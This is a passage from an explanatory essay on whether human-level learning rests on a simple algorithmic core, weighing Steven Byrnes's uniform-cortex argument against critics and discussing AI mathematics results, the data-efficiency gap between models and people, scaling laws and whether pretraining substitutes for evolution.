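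A commenter on Byrnes's post concludes that each part of the brain's algorithm should be useful on its own, which is encouraging for engineers. Another replies that this depends on the order in which engineers rediscover the parts. Inventors developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have no working engine until the last piece is in place. Similarly, a change that helped an ape with a working brain might do nothing for a half-built AI.

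Researchers can also use theories, run experiments and study real brains, any of which can rule out huge numbers of possibilities at once. The length of the answer doesn't show how much these narrow the search.

### Byrnes's case for a compact core

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a better case that human-level learning has a "simple(ish) core", and his case depends much less on the comparison with chimpanzees. He argues that the cortex, which has about 100 million repeating units of roughly six layers each, is more or less one learning algorithm that begins with random connections and learns from experience. People have used the same brain design to invent farming, computers and rockets, though nothing in their ancestors' lives required rocket engineering. That would be surprising if the brain were a collection of special-purpose tricks. Byrnes mentions the size of the genome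 and the short distance between humans and chimpanzees mainly for readers who doubt that the cortex is so uniform.

Byrnes expects superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in nearly every field, to come from a different, more brain-like kind of AI, not from today's large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text. He guesses that one gaming graphics chip could train this brain-like AI to human level. He thinks that once such a system did anything impressive, it might need only 0 to 30 person-years of further research to become superintelligent. Unlike Yudkowsky's scenario, this doesn't require an AI that improves itself.

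The uniform cortex is evidence for a compact algorithm, but it weakens the argument from chimpanzees. If the core algorithm lies in the basic organisation of the cortex, which is far older than the split between humans and chimpanzees, then mice have it too, and the human branch didn't add it. The small human step then wouldn't show how hard the core was to find. One commenter suggests that rats may already have all the fundamental insights. On this view, evolution needed many more genetic changes just to supply a larger brain with blood and protect it from cancer, whereas a programmer could scale up a program by changing one number and buying more chips.

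Byrnes accepts that a simple idea can be hard to find, as with many mathematical proofs that are elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to discover. His critics think this also applies to the later stages of development. One points out that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern LLM, yet developers needed years of research to reach today's performance. Another imagines a brain algorithm with 20 separate innovations, which would fit easily in the genome. The first few might produce an expensive or mediocre AI, and the rest could take many more years. Byrnes replies that a brain-like AI with important parts missing wouldn't do anything that existing AI can't, so it would look impressive only when it was nearly finished. This is possible, but it is a guess, because nobody has built such an AI.

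Other critics doubt that the missing ingredient is in the cortex. In the discussion of *Foom & Doom 1*, one cites a neuroscientist's view that machine learning has already discovered many of the cortex's secrets, and notes that several quite different network designs now perform about equally well. Another, who has modelled the basal ganglia, thinks the cortex and LLMs both build predictive models of the world, and that LLMs mainly lack an equivalent of the structures beneath the cortex. In Patel's interview *Adam Marblestone*, Marblestone says the brain's secret lies in its reward functions, the built-in signals that guide what it learns. If he is right, the learning algorithm could be simple and already known, and the hard part would be a long list of innate drives.

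### What AI systems had achieved by late 2026

Byrnes wrote in 2025 that LLMs get nearly all their power from imitating human text, which naturally limits them to what humans already know. In the comments, a reader who works with mathematics complained that OpenAI's o3 model gave a faulty proof at least 95% of the time when asked for anything difficult. Another reader asked whether AI could get past this limit by practising on problems that a computer can check, since the proof language Lean can confirm a correct answer that no human knew.

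AI has already passed that ceiling in mathematics. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses LLMs to write programs and keeps the ones that score best, found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method Volker Strassen published in 1969.

Leading AI systems reached this level without copying the innate priors that evolution built into human brains. They begin with random connection strengths, learn from enormous amounts of human-made data, and then practise on tasks with checkable answers. Developers made them more capable largely by adding data and computing power. So engineers evidently don't need to reproduce the step from ape to human to build a machine that can do research mathematics.

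But these systems were trained on data from people with evolved brains, and that data contains human concepts, explanations and habits of reasoning. A model can absorb some human priors from it without having any of the genes behind them. Its success doesn't show that a machine could have produced the same knowledge without people, or that the brain's algorithm is easy to find.

### Learning from little data

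The most striking remaining difference is how much data the models need. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million words or word fragments by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. Patel argues that even an educated model needs far more examples than an educated person to learn a new skill.

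People also get a lot of data from their senses, and *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) argues that counting this data removes much of the apparent gap in sample efficiency. Patel and Byrnes answer that people born blind, or deaf and blind, are generally as intelligent as anyone else. So abundant sensory data can't be essential, though a child might still learn a great deal from a smaller amount of touch and movement.

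A larger network can also learn more from each example, and the brain has perhaps 20 times as many connections as a leading model. But size has limited value under the scaling law that AI developers often use, in which a model's prediction error is:

E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28,

where N is the number of adjustable connection strengths, D is the amount of data, and E, A and B are constants. For a developer who divides a computing budget in the best way, the term for size is about 0.8 times the term for data. An infinitely large network would remove the size term, so the data term could grow 1.8-fold without increasing the error. That would reduce the data needed by a factor of about eight. Patel gives about ten, as does *Scaling hypothesis 2*, a 2026 discussion of the same question. Unless the law breaks down for much larger networks, size explains very little of a 50,000-fold gap.

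#### Does pretraining stand in for evolution?

Another explanation is that most of the learning happened in advance, during evolution. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, would then do for AI what evolution did for animals. In a post that MarketNews reprinted, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called pretraining "our crappy evolution" because it saves a network from starting from scratch. But in an October 2025 interview that Willison quotes, Karpathy also said that developers are building "ghosts or spirits" rather than animals, because they train AI by imitation.

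Patel, who conducted the interview, sees less of a likeness. Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* summarises Patel's objection that evolution had to fit everything into 3 gigabytes of DNA, so it must have found a way of learning rather than a store of knowledge. In his 2026 essay, Patel notes that leading models take up terabytes, and compares evolution to choosing a network's settings and goals before training begins. The genome holds only about 750 megabytes, which strengthens his point. It could still contain valuable priors in compressed form, as Shuvaev and colleagues' small networks did, but pretraining must also do much of what a human brain does during childhood.

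Ojha's *Ilya Declares the End of the Scaling Era* describes the view of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that evolution could account for skills such as vision and walking, which animals have needed for millions of years, but not for mathematics or programming. Because people learn those quickly too, he suggests they "might have just better machine learning, period". *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* is sceptical and treats comparisons between pretraining and evolution as speculation.

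However, general expectations can help with new tasks. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, who disguised the objects in a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise ladders, enemies or keys by sight. The time needed to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. The players had relied heavily on what they already expected of the world, although the experiment can't separate inherited expectations from learned ones.

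#### Less data, more computing

Machines can already learn quickly in small, simple worlds. EfficientZero V2, a program that builds an internal model of a game and plans with it, beat the human benchmark on a typical Atari game after the equivalent of two hours' play. It did this without any evolved knowledge of objects or gravity, but it did badly at some long games with rare rewards, where human players can guess what to try.

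Such programs save data by doing more calculation with each example. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* concludes that training a general system of this kind would probably take at least 1,000 times the computing power of the best consumer graphics chip. Byrnes guesses that one such chip would be enough. The two estimates differ on how much computation a learning algorithm needs once someone has found it, and even an algorithm short enough to print on one page could need a data centre to run.
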